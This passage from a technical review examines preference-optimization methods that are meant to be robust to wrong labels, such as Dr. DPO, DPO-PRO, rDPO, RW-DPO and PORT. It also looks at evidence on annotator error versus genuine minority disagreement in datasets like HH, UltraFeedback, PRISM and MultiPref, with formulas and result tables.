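Dr. DPO leads at every flip rate, but most of its lead exists even without flipped labels. It is 2.6 points ahead of DPO with no flips and 3.6 points ahead with 40% of labels flipped. DPO loses 8.4 points over that range and Dr. DPO loses 7.4, so Dr. DPO's greater resistance to added flips accounts for about one point of its final lead.

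Wu and colleagues interpret Dr. DPO's lead at 0% flipped labels as a sign that HH already contains wrong labels. That may be right, but Dr. DPO also gives less weight to near-ties, hard cases and minority preferences. Since the test labels come from the same annotators as the training labels, favouring the majority would raise accuracy regardless of why the minority disagreed.

The win rates are odder, because Dr. DPO did better with flipped labels than without them. GPT-4 compared each model's replies with the replies that the annotators had chosen. With 40% of labels flipped, DPO won 49.0% of the comparisons and Dr. DPO won 61.7%. Without flips, Dr. DPO won 56.7%. In a second evaluation, at a different temperature setting, Dr. DPO won 56.7% with flips and 53.6% without, and DPO's win rate hardly changed (48.5% and 48.3%).

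Wrong labels can't have taught the model what people prefer, so the win rate must partly measure something else. Perhaps contradictory labels keep the model closer to its starting point, and GPT-4 may favor the resulting responses. Whatever the cause, a win rate that rises with the number of errors is weak evidence of robustness to errors, so accuracy is the safer measure here.

None of these experiments tests preference shift. Wu and colleagues also masked and replaced tokens in the text and evaluated the models on MT-Bench, a separate set of prompts, but they did not change whose preferences the model should serve.

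### An adversary that may alter only the label

DPO-PRO, the method of Kim and colleagues, moves no weight between pairs at all. It starts from a soft label, the estimated probability $q$ that people prefer response 1 to response 2. This may come from several annotators' votes, from repeated queries to a language-model judge or from a reward model's scores. The adversary may replace $q$ by another probability $p$ within a chi-squared distance $\rho$. For a choice between two outcomes that distance is

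$$\frac{(p-q)^2}{q} + \frac{(p-q)^2}{1-q} = \frac{(p-q)^2}{q(1-q)},$$

so $p$ can differ from $q$ by at most $\sqrt{\rho\,q(1-q)}$.

Let $m$ be the margin in favour of response 1. The loss on the pair is $p\,\ell(m) + (1-p)\,\ell(-m)$, where $\ell(m) = -\log\sigma(m)$. Because $\ell(m) - \ell(-m) = -m$, the loss is a straight line in $p$ with slope $-m$, and the adversary goes to one end of the allowed range:

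$$\hat p = \begin{cases} q - \sqrt{\rho\,q(1-q)} & \text{if the model favours response 1,}\\ q + \sqrt{\rho\,q(1-q)} & \text{if it favours response 2,}\end{cases}$$

cut off at 0 and 1.

The adversary thus always moves the label toward the response that the model ranks lower. Suppose $q = 0.8$ and $\rho = 0.1$. If the model also ranks response 1 higher, the label softens to 0.67. If the model ranks response 2 higher, the label hardens to 0.93. Wrong labels that contradict the model's ranking therefore gain a little influence, as in other worst-case methods. When the model's margin against such a label is 2, the pair's influence on the model rises by about a fifth, from 0.68 to 0.81.

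With a single recorded vote, $q$ is 0 or 1, so the square root is zero and DPO-PRO is ordinary DPO. Kim and colleagues suggest replacing 1 with $1-\epsilon$ to keep some protection.

With many votes the method does something useful for minorities. If nine out of ten people prefer response 1, DPO settles at a margin of 2.20. DPO-PRO with $\rho = 0.1$ settles at 1.42, very close to the 1.39 that gave equal regret in the error world and the minority world. When opinion is more evenly divided, the model learns nothing from the pair. The best margin is exactly 0 whenever

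$$\left|q - \tfrac12\right| \le \tfrac12\sqrt{\frac{\rho}{1+\rho}},$$

which for $\rho = 0.1$ covers every split between 35–65 and 65–35.

This threshold explains much of the pattern in the experimental results. Kim and colleagues trained a small Phi-3 model on UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 60,000 comparisons, and used a reward model's preferences as the truth. They mixed each true preference with its opposite, with weight $\alpha$ on the opposite. The table gives the percentage of prompts on which the reward model scored the trained model's response above the dataset's chosen one.

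| Training method | $\alpha = 0$ | $\alpha = 0.3$ | $\alpha = 0.6$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 29.8 | 28.2 | 21.8 |
| Dr. DPO | 29.4 | 29.1 | 21.4 |
| DPO-PRO, $\rho = 0.008$ | 32.6 | 27.8 | 22.0 |
| DPO-PRO, $\rho = 0.03$ | 31.3 | 27.7 | 23.2 |
| DPO-PRO, $\rho = 0.1$ | 27.2 | 27.0 | 24.1 |

In Kim and colleagues' figures, Dr. DPO comes first on the reward-model measures at 30% noise, and plain DPO comes second. This contradicts their statement that DPO-PRO beats the baselines on these measures at every noise level. GPT-4o-mini, acting as a second judge, also ranked Dr. DPO first, both at 30% noise (38.8%, against 36.2% for DPO and at most 35.2% for DPO-PRO) and without noise.

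DPO-PRO's clear win comes at $\alpha = 0.6$, which is a strange test because switching 60% of a preference makes the data favour the wrong response on balance. A true preference of 90% becomes a recorded one of 42%, so a perfect learner would learn to do the opposite of what people want. Every recorded probability lies between 0.4 and 0.6, so with $\rho = 0.1$ the threshold covers all of them and the best margin is 0 on every pair. DPO-PRO therefore wins because it does not learn from these labels. This caution has some value if one suspects that the labels are worse than useless, but the result has little bearing on data in which most labels are right.

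A second experiment is closer to the method's intended use. A Llama model wrote reward functions for a maternal health programme in which health workers can make only a limited number of calls each week, and a language-model judge compared each pair of functions ten times to produce the soft label. With 30% label switching, DPO-PRO won 63.9% of comparisons with the dataset's reward functions, Dr. DPO 54.8% and DPO 45.0%. Without switching, DPO won 55.0%, Dr. DPO 40.0% and DPO-PRO 35.3%. Both robust methods again did better with corrupted labels than with clean ones, which is a reason for caution about the 30% result.

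### Errors in whole rankings

UltraFeedback has four responses to each prompt, so one can train on the full ranking. *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* uses the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry by treating a ranking as a series of choices: the best of all the responses, then the best of those left, and so on. The adversary may replace the recorded ranking by any other with probability $\rho$, so the loss is

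$$(1-\rho)\,\ell(\text{recorded ranking}) + \rho\,\ell(\text{worst ranking}).$$

The worst possible ranking is the model's own ranking reversed, so finding it doesn't require searching through every ranking. The loss is largest when high-scoring responses remain unchosen for as long as possible. With two responses, the formula becomes $\ell(m) + \rho\max(m, 0)$, the same as the preference part of TPO, which never raises the weight of a pair that the model gets wrong.

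The experiment used near-tie errors, which swap the two neighbouring responses with the closest scores, and top-rank errors, which promote a worse response to first place. Kendall's $\tau$ measures how well the model's ranking agrees with the clean one. It is 1 when the rankings match, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. The comparison included KLDPO and the total-variation method of Mandal and colleagues, both of which raise the weight of badly fitted pairs. These are the results for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model.

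| Errors in training rankings | DPO | Total variation | KLDPO, $\tau = 1$ | Listwise | Robust listwise, $\rho = 0.05$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.316 | 0.338 | 0.331 | 0.362 | 0.347 |
| Near-tie, 40% | 0.291 | 0.319 | 0.318 | 0.348 | 0.356 |
| Near-tie, 100% | 0.281 | 0.310 | 0.310 | 0.322 | 0.327 |
| Top-rank, 40% | 0.302 | 0.282 | 0.296 | 0.321 | 0.329 |
| Top-rank, 100% | 0.039 | −0.056 | −0.016 | 0.103 | 0.146 |

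The middle columns are the most direct evidence so far on how worst-case weights affect training on wrong preference labels. Both methods beat DPO on clean rankings. They keep their lead even when every ranking contains a near-tie error, as expected, since these errors add little loss. Top-rank errors produce large losses, and both methods do worse than DPO when 40% of the rankings contain them.

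The pattern matches the theory's prediction, but the differences are small, and a 0.6-billion-parameter model didn't reproduce it. In that model, KLDPO scored lower than DPO on clean rankings (0.277 against 0.298) and higher with 40% top-rank errors (0.263 against 0.244). The experiment also doesn't combine the errors with a shift in preferences, so it doesn't test the worst-case methods under the conditions their extra weight is meant for.

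The robust listwise method is sensitive to the choice of $\rho$. It beats the plain listwise loss under every kind of error in the table at $\rho = 0.05$, but does worse than the plain loss in all five rows at $\rho = 0.10$. Because the adversary only rearranges responses to a given prompt, the method also can't give more weight to prompts on which a neglected group differs.

### Subtracting a known rate of errors

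A method can also correct for wrong labels without trying to find them. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) introduced rDPO, which assumes that a known fraction $\varepsilon$ of labels is flipped at random and changes the loss so that the errors cancel on average. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the formula as

$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m) - \varepsilon\,\ell(-m)}{1-2\varepsilon} = \ell(m) - \frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}\,m.$$

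The right-hand side follows from $\ell(-m) = \ell(m) + m$ and shows more clearly how the method works. Every pair gets a constant extra push toward its recorded label, 0.125 when $\varepsilon = 0.1$. Flipped pairs get this push too, but correct pairs outnumber them, and the surplus exactly offsets the confidence lost to the flips. In the 100-pair dataset, the flipped pairs' share of the pull falls from 36% to 27%, and the minority's from 25% to 20%.

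On similar pairs with a dissenting fraction $f$, rDPO learns a dissent of

$$\frac{f-\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the loss treats 20% dissent as 12.5% and 10% dissent as none. If $\varepsilon$ matches the true flip rate, this is fair to minorities on average. But if the flips are unevenly spread, some kinds of pairs have less dissent than $\varepsilon$, and for those pairs the loss falls without limit as the margin grows.

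Conservative DPO (cDPO) has nearly the same formula as rDPO, but the term it adds to the DPO loss has the opposite sign. It smooths the labels, which turns the loss into $\ell(m) + \varepsilon m$ and pushes every pair away from its label. Flipped labels already make a model underconfident, and smoothing makes it more so. In one comparison, discussed below, cDPO did worse than plain DPO at every flip rate, while rDPO recovered some of the lost performance. But rDPO was given the true flip rate, which a developer with real annotations would have to guess.

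### Filtering and clipping

Other methods reduce the influence of individual pairs that seem wrong. *ROPO* (2024) alternates between training with a loss that suppresses the gradients of highly uncertain pairs and filtering out pairs with a high loss. It also samples new responses to recover information that might be lost with the discarded prompts. But the filter still removes minority preferences that look like errors, even if their prompts are reused.

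Hölder-DPO, from *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (2025), uses a loss with the redescending property, meaning that an example's influence rises and then falls back to zero as the example becomes more extreme. According to the paper, no earlier variant of DPO has this property. That seems to conflict with Dr. DPO, which at $\beta' = 1$ weights each example's gradient in proportion to $\sigma(m)\sigma(-m)$, a weight that also fades at very negative margins, though the exact definitions may differ.

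Hölder-DPO also estimates how many labels are wrong, and which ones, without a clean validation set. The paper reports that it detects flipped labels accurately and that removing the examples it flags from HH improves other methods as well. In unaltered data, though, the method finds labels that are inconsistent with the fitted model. Some of these may reflect minority preferences, so calling them all noise is a further assumption.

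Clipping, or winsorizing, replaces values beyond some limit with the limit itself, which is gentler than filtering them out. *CompassDPO* (2026), called Winsorized DPO in its first version, targets safety training and uses DPO's margin to control how far unreliable comparisons can distort each batch's update. The effect of clipping on a minority depends on which quantity is clipped. Capping the loss removes the gradient of every pair above the cap, which amounts to filtering, while capping a pair's pull leaves it with some influence. In the 100-pair dataset, capping each pair's pull at 0.5 would reduce the flipped pairs' share from 36% to 26% and keep the minority's at about a quarter. This preserves more of the minority's influence than Dr. DPO does, but also more of the errors' influence.

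One can also train a second network to set the weights, as *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) does using features of the model's implicit rewards. With 20% or 30% of labels flipped in a summarisation dataset, the learned weights differ clearly between clean and flipped pairs. With 40% flipped in HH, the two sets of weights become very similar because the features no longer distinguish clean pairs from flipped ones.

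### How much one vote can reveal

There is a limit that applies to every method of this kind, which Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, work out exactly. Suppose one knew the true margin $d$ on a pair, and a flipped and an unflipped label were equally likely beforehand. Even the best possible guess from one vote is then wrong with probability

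$$\frac{1}{1+e^{|d|}}.$$

When 90% of people prefer response A, the margin $d$ is 2.2 and the guess is wrong 10% of the time. Finding all the flips among $n$ pairs requires margins of order $\log n$, or about 10 for 20,000 pairs. Margins that large mean people agree almost unanimously on every pair, but real preferences are rarely so one-sided.

Their method, RW-DPO, therefore aims only at strong contradictions. It gives each pair a reliability $w$ between 0 and 1 and models the probability of the recorded label as

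$$w\,\sigma(m) + (1-w)\,\sigma(-m).$$

At $w = 1$ this is ordinary DPO, at $w = \tfrac12$ the pair has no effect, and at $w = 0$ the label counts as reversed. A penalty keeps $w$ at exactly 1 for pairs that the model agrees with or contradicts only mildly. Reversal is the greatest danger to a minority because it counts a dissenting vote as a vote for the majority instead of just ignoring it.

In simulations where only clear-cut pairs had flipped labels, RW-DPO flagged 95% of the flipped labels and 0.8% of the correct ones. It was far less precise on a language model. Luo and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 19,852 UltraFeedback comparisons. The scores are win rates against DPO trained on clean labels, as judged by a reward model, so a score of 50 means the two models are equally good.

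| Training method | 0% flipped | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0 | 45.9 | 41.7 | 34.5 |
| cDPO | – | 43.9 | 36.6 | 29.9 |
| rDPO | – | 49.4 | 46.6 | 40.0 |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8 | 53.7 | 54.2 | 54.0 |
| RW-DPO | 52.8 | 53.4 | 53.7 | 55.1 |

*PLC-DPO* (2026) treats each pair as a mixture of three possibilities (clean, flipped or tied) and blends the corresponding losses. Both methods that evaluate pairs individually maintain their win rates as more labels are flipped, while DPO's declines.

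But it isn't clear that they do so by finding the flips. RW-DPO flagged about 30% of the flipped pairs and 11–13% of the correct ones, so at a 10% flip rate, three quarters of its flags fell on correct labels. Settings that only lowered the weight of flagged pairs, without reversing their labels, limited the harm from these mistakes. PLC-DPO was even less selective. Luo and colleagues measured how much of its total correction fell on flipped pairs and got 10%, 20% and 30% at the three flip rates, exactly what correcting pairs at random would give. They measured this on the final model, so the targeting may have been better earlier in training. Even so, PLC-DPO matched RW-DPO's win rate, and both beat DPO when no labels were flipped, so some of the benefit probably comes from restraining the model in general. Accuracy on clean preferences fell slightly with both methods, another sign that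 the win rate depends on something besides how well the model fits people's choices.

The correct labels that RW-DPO flags are the ones the model contradicts, so they aren't a random sample. Any minority preferences in the data would be among them. Luo and colleagues didn't examine which correct labels were flagged.

### Weighting single tokens

All of these methods treat a response as right or wrong as a whole. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *PORT*, point out that a rejected response can contain correct steps and a chosen one can contain mistakes. Their method weights each token position $t$ by

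$$w_t = \gamma\, e^{-\rho\,(F_{l,t} - F_{w,t})},$$

where $F_{w,t}$ and $F_{l,t}$ are the percentile ranks, within the batch, of the probabilities that the model gives to the chosen and the rejected response's tokens at that position. If the rejected token is much the more probable, the position counts for less.

With the paper's settings, $\gamma = 1.5$ and $\rho = 0.3$, the weights lie between 1.1 and 2.0, so the reweighting is mild. The weights average roughly 1.5, which has much the same effect as raising DPO's $\beta$ by half. It is hard to say how much of the benefit comes from this overall increase and how much from the differences between tokens.

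With 30% of labels flipped on the AlpacaFarm benchmark, a Llama 2 model trained with PORT had a GPT-judged win rate of 67.6%, compared with 62.1% for rDPO, 61.6% for Dr. DPO and 56.8% for DPO. On HH, as the proportion of flipped labels rose from 20% to 40%, the share of responses that a safety model rated safe fell from 0.56 to 0.53 for PORT and from 0.45 to 0.38 for DPO.

In Zhu and colleagues' theory, lowering the weight of suspicious pairs helps under random flips when the flip rate exceeds the average of $\sigma(-m)$. At the start of training, every margin $m$ is 0 and that average is one half, so for any flip rate below 50% the reweighting can remove more signal than noise. It helps later, once the model separates most clean pairs. RW-DPO needed a trained model for the same reason, and its flags became more precise after a second pass through the data.

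A small diagnostic by Zhu and colleagues shows PORT's likely effect on minorities. They split 128 pairs by how clearly the initial model already favoured the chosen response. Both halves reached a similarly low loss within 30 steps under DPO, but under PORT the half with little initial separation lagged well behind. They regard this as safe handling of doubtful labels, and a reward model's rankings did match only 59% of the labels in that half, compared with 83% in the other. But preferences that the initial model doesn't already reflect are also what a developer would hope to learn from an under-represented group.

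### Random flips, real errors and missing minorities

A flexible model with enough data still learns the correct ordering when fewer than half of the labels are flipped at random. Errors that depend on the content can be harder to overcome because they can make most of the votes on a comparison wrong.

Two of these papers compared random flips with flips that depended on the pair. In the simulations of Luo and colleagues, RW-DPO and the other methods all learned a direction of preference that was about 22 degrees off under random flips and 32 degrees off when the flips depended on a feature of the pair. With correct labels it was 9 degrees off in both cases. The corrections mostly restored the model's lost confidence and did little to correct the direction. Zhu and colleagues compared 40% random flips on HH with flips concentrated on pairs of similar quality. DPO's safety score was 0.38 under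 both, but with the concentrated flips Dr. DPO's advantage over DPO fell from 0.10 to 0.06 and PORT's fell from 0.15 to 0.11.

Consistent labelling errors are worse for favourable reweighting than either test suggests, because the model learns the errors and then fits the mislabelled pairs well. If such a pair has a margin of 2, Dr. DPO gives it 2.3 times the weight of a correctly labelled minority preference with a margin of −0.5.

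Flipping labels also leaves the population unchanged, so the test labels come from the same mixture of people as the training labels. The experimenter knows that the added dissent is error, so a method can only gain by overruling it. Any minority already in the data affects the score only in proportion to its size. A method that gained four points of accuracy on the majority but got every preference of a 3% minority wrong would still score higher overall.

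## Observations of real preference datasets: error, disagreement and difficulty

Robust objectives give the most weight to the pairs that a model fits worst, so their effect on real data depends on what those pairs are. Researchers have compared annotators' answers with each other's and with their own repeated answers, trained models without the hardest pairs, and relabelled pairs whose labels a trained model contradicts.

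### Where the figure of 20% to 40% comes from

Papers on noisy preferences often repeat that 20% to 40% of preference labels are wrong. The figure comes from *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024), which collected "noise rates" from earlier work. Most of these rates measure how often an AI judge (15% to about 41%) or a trained reward model (21% to 37%) disagrees with human labels. The human labels are assumed to be correct, so these rates measure the models' errors, not the annotators'.

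The only rate for human labels, 19% to 37%, comes from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023). Gao, Alon and Metzler attribute it to crowd workers, but the 58 labellers were mostly graduate students. Two labellers agreed 81% of the time when both picked a winner and 63% of the time when a tie also counted as an answer, which leaves disagreement rates of 19% and 37%. In about two thirds of the disagreements behind the 37% figure, one labeller called a tie and the other picked a winner. The two labellers chose opposite winners in about 91 of 721 comparisons, or 13%.

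The disagreement rate also overstates the error rate. If every question has a right answer and two annotators each miss it independently with probability $e$, they disagree with probability $2e(1-e)$. A 19% disagreement rate then requires an error rate of only 11%.

The same reasoning works with more votes per pair. MultiPref has four annotators for each of its 10,000 pairs, and HelpSteer2 has three to five for each of its 12,000. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues found opposing votes on 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting pairs where nobody had more than a slight preference. For older data, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, cite 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and the crowd workers who labelled HH, and 73% among OpenAI's labellers. The last column shows the error rate that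 would explain all the disagreement.

| Data | Observed disagreement | Implied error rate |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench, ties excluded | 19% of vote pairs | 11% |
| OpenAI's labellers | 27% of vote pairs | 16% |
| HH, researchers and crowd workers | 37% of vote pairs | 25% |
| MultiPref | 39% of response pairs | 12% |
| HelpSteer2 | 24% of response pairs | 5–9% |

These figures are upper bounds on the rate of independent mistakes. If the HH researchers made no mistakes, the crowd workers' error rate would be 37%. But the same disagreement could arise without any mistakes if 74% of the pairs were exact ties and people chose at random. HH probably contains many near-ties, since *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) found that its paired responses are much more similar than those in other datasets.

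Errors that annotators share don't show up as disagreement. The clearest known case is in UltraFeedback, whose labels come from GPT-4's ratings. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) reports that a scoring bug went unnoticed for months after the release, and that correcting it changed the preferred response in nearly half of the examples. People found the bug by reading the data. A reward model's accuracy would be a poor way to detect such errors, because it fell by only 0.9 points when Wu flipped 10% of the labels in HH.

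### Annotators who contradict themselves

Comparing an annotator's answers to the same question gives more direct evidence of carelessness. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) searched PRISM for cases where one person had rated two nearly identical prompt-response pairs. The two ratings differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale in 136 of 683 cases (20%).

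The text was identical in 44 of the 136 cases. One annotator rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 as non-attitudes, meaning that the person had no opinion but answered anyway. They attributed 14 to preferences formed on the spot, such as ratings of 87 and 54 for a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. Four seemed to reflect confusion about the task, and one a real but unsettled view.

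The researchers inferred these states of mind largely from the content. The 57% classified as non-attitudes is a share of the 44 cases, all of which were inconsistent, not of all labels. Inattention could also explain the inconsistency, but Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistency persists among annotators who pass attention checks. Which explanation is right makes little difference for training, since a rating without an opinion behind it is as hard to reproduce as a careless mistake.

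The 20% also doesn't translate into flipped labels. According to *PRISM-X* (2026), PRISM participants moved a slider between "Terrible" and "Perfect" without seeing the number. A preference label depends only on which response got the higher score, so someone in a more generous mood can raise both scores without changing the label. If the 25% inconsistency that Xu and Jurgens cite from other language tasks came entirely from independent mistakes on questions with two answers, it would correspond to an error rate of about 15%.

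Ghafouri and colleagues also examined PluriHarms, where 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were. When two prompts asked for the same thing in different words, 17% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. The more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average, and removing highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The researchers conclude that inconsistent annotators tend to be more permissive. A ceiling effect could explain part of this, because someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

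Their most useful result for group DRO is that annotators' demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little or none of the variation in inconsistency. If this holds for other data, carelessness alone won't make one demographic group's labels much noisier than another's. Groups may still differ in how much their members disagree.

Asking annotators to confirm their labels would be a weak check, because people will evidently defend a flipped label if told it is theirs. Wu had 50 people compare pairs of responses and then justify their choices. On four trials each, the justification page presented the response they had rejected as their choice. They failed to notice 91% of the 200 swaps. This doesn't mean that the original choices were random, because the page showed only one response and some of the justifications still fitted the original choice.

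### Disagreement between people

Zhang, Wang and colleagues read samples of diverging pairs from MultiPref and HelpSteer2 and recorded the likely causes. A pair could have more than one. These were the most common causes outside refusals:

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request with several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
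| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

They conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than annotator mistakes. The last row comes closest to annotator mistakes, since it covers false or garbled responses that one annotator may have overlooked. Multiplying its share by the share of pairs that diverge gives between 5% and 6% of all pairs in each dataset.

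However, the text of the responses doesn't show whether an annotator misclicked. If an annotator misclicked on a pair with one long and one short response, a researcher reading it later would probably attribute the disagreement to length. The table therefore shows that personal taste could explain most disagreements, but it doesn't rule out that many were slips.

Loss doesn't separate mistakes from sincere disagreement either. Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained reward models on these datasets and found that the models favoured one response about as strongly on diverging pairs as on pairs where people agreed, even when training used every individual vote. A sincere minority vote can therefore have as high a loss as a mistake on an easy pair.

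Preferences also vary a great deal within countries. Zhang, Milli and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, who chose between responses written to express different values. In every country, a substantial share of people fell on each side of both the divide between traditional and secular values and the divide between economic and physical security and self-expression. Group DRO that uses countries as its groups would not protect a minority within a country.

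Some of this spread is chance. Each person saw 20 of the 60 prompts, so about seven would concern any one dimension if the prompts were evenly split. The study scored choices as 0, 0.5 or 1 and averaged them. Someone who picked at random among the three scored responses would average around 0.5, with a standard deviation of about 0.15, so careless participants would also scatter across the value map. One could separate them from people with stable values by checking whether each person's choices on half of the prompts predict their choices on the other half.

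Community Alignment, the dataset from the same project, would allow similar checks. It has 233,319 comparisons, with many conversations per annotator and written reasons for 44% of the choices. At least ten annotators judged each of 2,582 sets of responses. PRISM also links each rating to an annotator and a detailed profile, but its participants rated responses to their own prompts, so different people rarely judged the same pair.

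Other datasets have lost this information through cleaning. The public version of HelpSteer2 leaves out samples with high disagreement. Annotators for *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) prioritized objective, uncontroversial pairs and discarded those they couldn't decide, even though they could consult search engines and language models. The developers had found many pairs in their pool extremely ambiguous. A low error rate in such a curated set is weak evidence about the raw data, and the curation may have removed minority preferences along with mistakes.

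### Training without the hardest pairs

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* that leaving out the worst-fitted pairs made models better, which suggests that those pairs are not mostly useful. Their method, Selective DPO, trains models on one half of the data and measures the DPO loss on the other half, so memorising a wrong label can't lower its measured loss. It repeats this with three random splits, then keeps the pairs with the lowest average loss and trains on them from easy to hard.

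Half of UltraFeedback was kept. The table gives win rates in per cent, with those on AlpacaEval 2 corrected for response length. Label flipping, one of the baselines, reverses labels that are wrong according to the reward model ArmoRM.

| Model and training | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, DPO | 15.1 | 10.4 |
| Mistral 7B, label flipping | 15.4 | 10.9 |
| Mistral 7B, Selective DPO | 27.1 | 17.0 |
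| Llama 3 8B, DPO | 18.2 | 15.9 |
| Llama 3 8B, label flipping | 19.1 | 16.2 |
| Llama 3 8B, Selective DPO | 24.9 | 24.1 |

The gains are large, though the researchers chose how much data to keep partly based on results on AlpacaEval's prompts. In a separate comparison, shuffling the easy pairs worked about as well as sorting them, so most of the benefit came from leaving out the hard pairs.

Gao, Li and colleagues argue that most hard pairs are too difficult for the model rather than mislabelled. In one test, they flipped the labels of the hardest 40%, which didn't help. If a fraction $f$ of those labels had been wrong, flipping would have changed the fraction to $1-f$, so $f$ was probably not much above one half, which still allows for many errors. They also ran this test with only one model, on a small dataset they describe as high-quality, Argilla-dpo-mix-7k. Hard pairs did more harm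 in UltraFeedback, which they say contains mislabelled examples.

Scores from ArmoRM and GPT-4 support the same conclusion as the flipping test. Hard pairs tended to have lower score margins in favour of the chosen response, but the distributions for easy, medium and hard pairs overlapped heavily. If most of the hard pairs had been plainly mislabelled, their margins should have been mostly negative.

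Larger models could use more of the data. The best share to keep was 64% for a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters, 71% with 7 billion and 81% with 14 billion. If the models rank pairs by difficulty in roughly the same order, about half of the pairs that the smallest model should skip are useful to the largest. Those pairs are unlikely to all be errors, but larger models may also tolerate more errors. In Wu's experiments on HH, flipping 16% of the labels halved the average margin of a reward model with 86 million parameters, while it took 33% to do the same to one with 2 billion parameters and a different architecture.

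Some of the dropped pairs were also useful for learning mathematics. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the Mistral model scored 30.4% after DPO and 14.5% after Selective DPO. Keeping 60% of the data instead of 50% raised the latter score to 28.6%. Gao, Li and colleagues attribute the lower score partly to answers in the wrong format, but the three other models they tested also scored lower, by 1 to 6 points.

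Pairs around the 60th percentile of loss had correct labels but required long additions or translation from Japanese into Filipino. The researchers judged two of the three pairs with the highest loss to be mislabelled. In one, the prompt asks for punctuation, and the chosen response adds a long description of a ferry route. In the other, the chosen response gushes about the World Cup without selecting any of the offered answers, while the rejected one is a plain "Yes." Among the easiest pairs, the gushing response is always the rejected one. The model had learned that pattern, so a label that reversed it produced a very high loss. Three pairs are too few to estimate an error rate, but they fit the theory that otherwise easy pairs with flipped labels have the highest losses.

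*FocalPO* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) kept all pairs but gave less weight to those the model ranks wrongly, by multiplying the DPO loss by $p^{0.05}$, where $p = \sigma(m)$. The length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 48.2% to 54.7% for Llama 3 8B and from 20.6% to 22.5% for Mistral 7B. On Arena-Hard the gains were 1.5 and 0.7 points.

The change is milder than its description suggests. Differentiating the loss gives a pull on each pair of

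$$p^{0.05}\,(1-p)\,(1 + 0.05\log p).$$

At a margin of −2, the pull is about 20% weaker than in DPO. It is still strongest at a margin slightly below −2, so misranked pairs count for more than well-ranked ones. Liu and colleagues also tried weighting in the other direction, with a factor of $1-p$, which did worse than DPO. This is evidence against emphasising hard pairs, but the comparison is not symmetrical, because the $1-p$ factor is much stronger and halves the loss of every pair at the start of training.

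They don't report how many of the misranked pairs were mislabelled. GPT-4 or ArmoRM supplied all their labels, and GPT-4 also supplied UltraFeedback's. High-loss pairs in these datasets may be judging errors, near-ties or hard cases, but they can't reflect a minority opinion among human annotators. We therefore can't infer from the benefit of dropping them what a developer would lose by dropping the hardest pairs from human data.

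### Relabelling what the model contradicts

Wang, Zheng and colleagues came closest to an audit of high-loss pairs in human data. They trained ten reward models on HH, each with the data in a different order, and averaged the ten margins for every pair. The average was negative for about 25% of the training pairs. They then sorted a validation set by average margin and had GPT-4 relabel it. GPT-4 agreed with the recorded label on 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the highest margins, 54.4% of those with margins near zero and 16.4% of the 500 with the lowest.

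In a pair near zero, the user might ask for help with a running routine and both responses might be clarifying questions, such as "What kind of running are you interested in?" It hardly matters which one an annotator picks, and 54.4% is close to the 50% one would expect for such pairs.

In a second experiment, Wang, Zheng and colleagues split the training data into tenths by margin and trained a new reward model on each. The models trained on the two lowest-margin tenths did worse than chance, and those trained on the next two did about as well as chance. Flipping the labels in the lowest two tenths made that data useful. Similarly, *RLTHF* (2025) flipped every label that a reward model contradicted, which was 25% of the labels in HH and 20% in a dataset of Reddit summaries. DPO's win rate against the starting model rose from 51.0% to 55.7% on HH and from 59.4% to 60.2% on the summaries.

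The success of flipping, which Wang, Zheng and colleagues take as confirmation that the labels were noisy, would also occur if nobody had made a mistake. If 75% of people sincerely prefer response A on a set of similar pairs, a good reward model disagrees with exactly the votes for B. A new model trained on those votes alone does worse than chance, and flipping them makes the data unanimous for A. The 25% is therefore an upper bound on visible errors, not an estimate of them.

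GPT-4's judgments add some independent information, because GPT-4 did not learn from these labels the way the ten reward models did. If its judgments matched the labels on half of the near-ties and on none of the other pairs, near-ties could make up at most 33% of the 500 lowest pairs. If GPT-4 is a reliable guide to what most people prefer, correct majority labels that are hard for the reward models could account for at most 16%.

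| Kind of pair | Possible share of the 500 lowest |
|---|---|
| Near-ties | 0–33% |
| Correct majority labels that the models get wrong | 0–16% |
| Errors and minority preferences combined | 67–84% |

No study discussed here breaks down the last row. The closest evidence comes from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, where labellers saw GPT-4's judgement whenever it differed from their own. They found it reasonable in 75% of cases but were willing to change their choice in 34%. If that 34% also applied to HH, between 23% and 28% of the lowest pairs would be mistakes the annotator would admit to.

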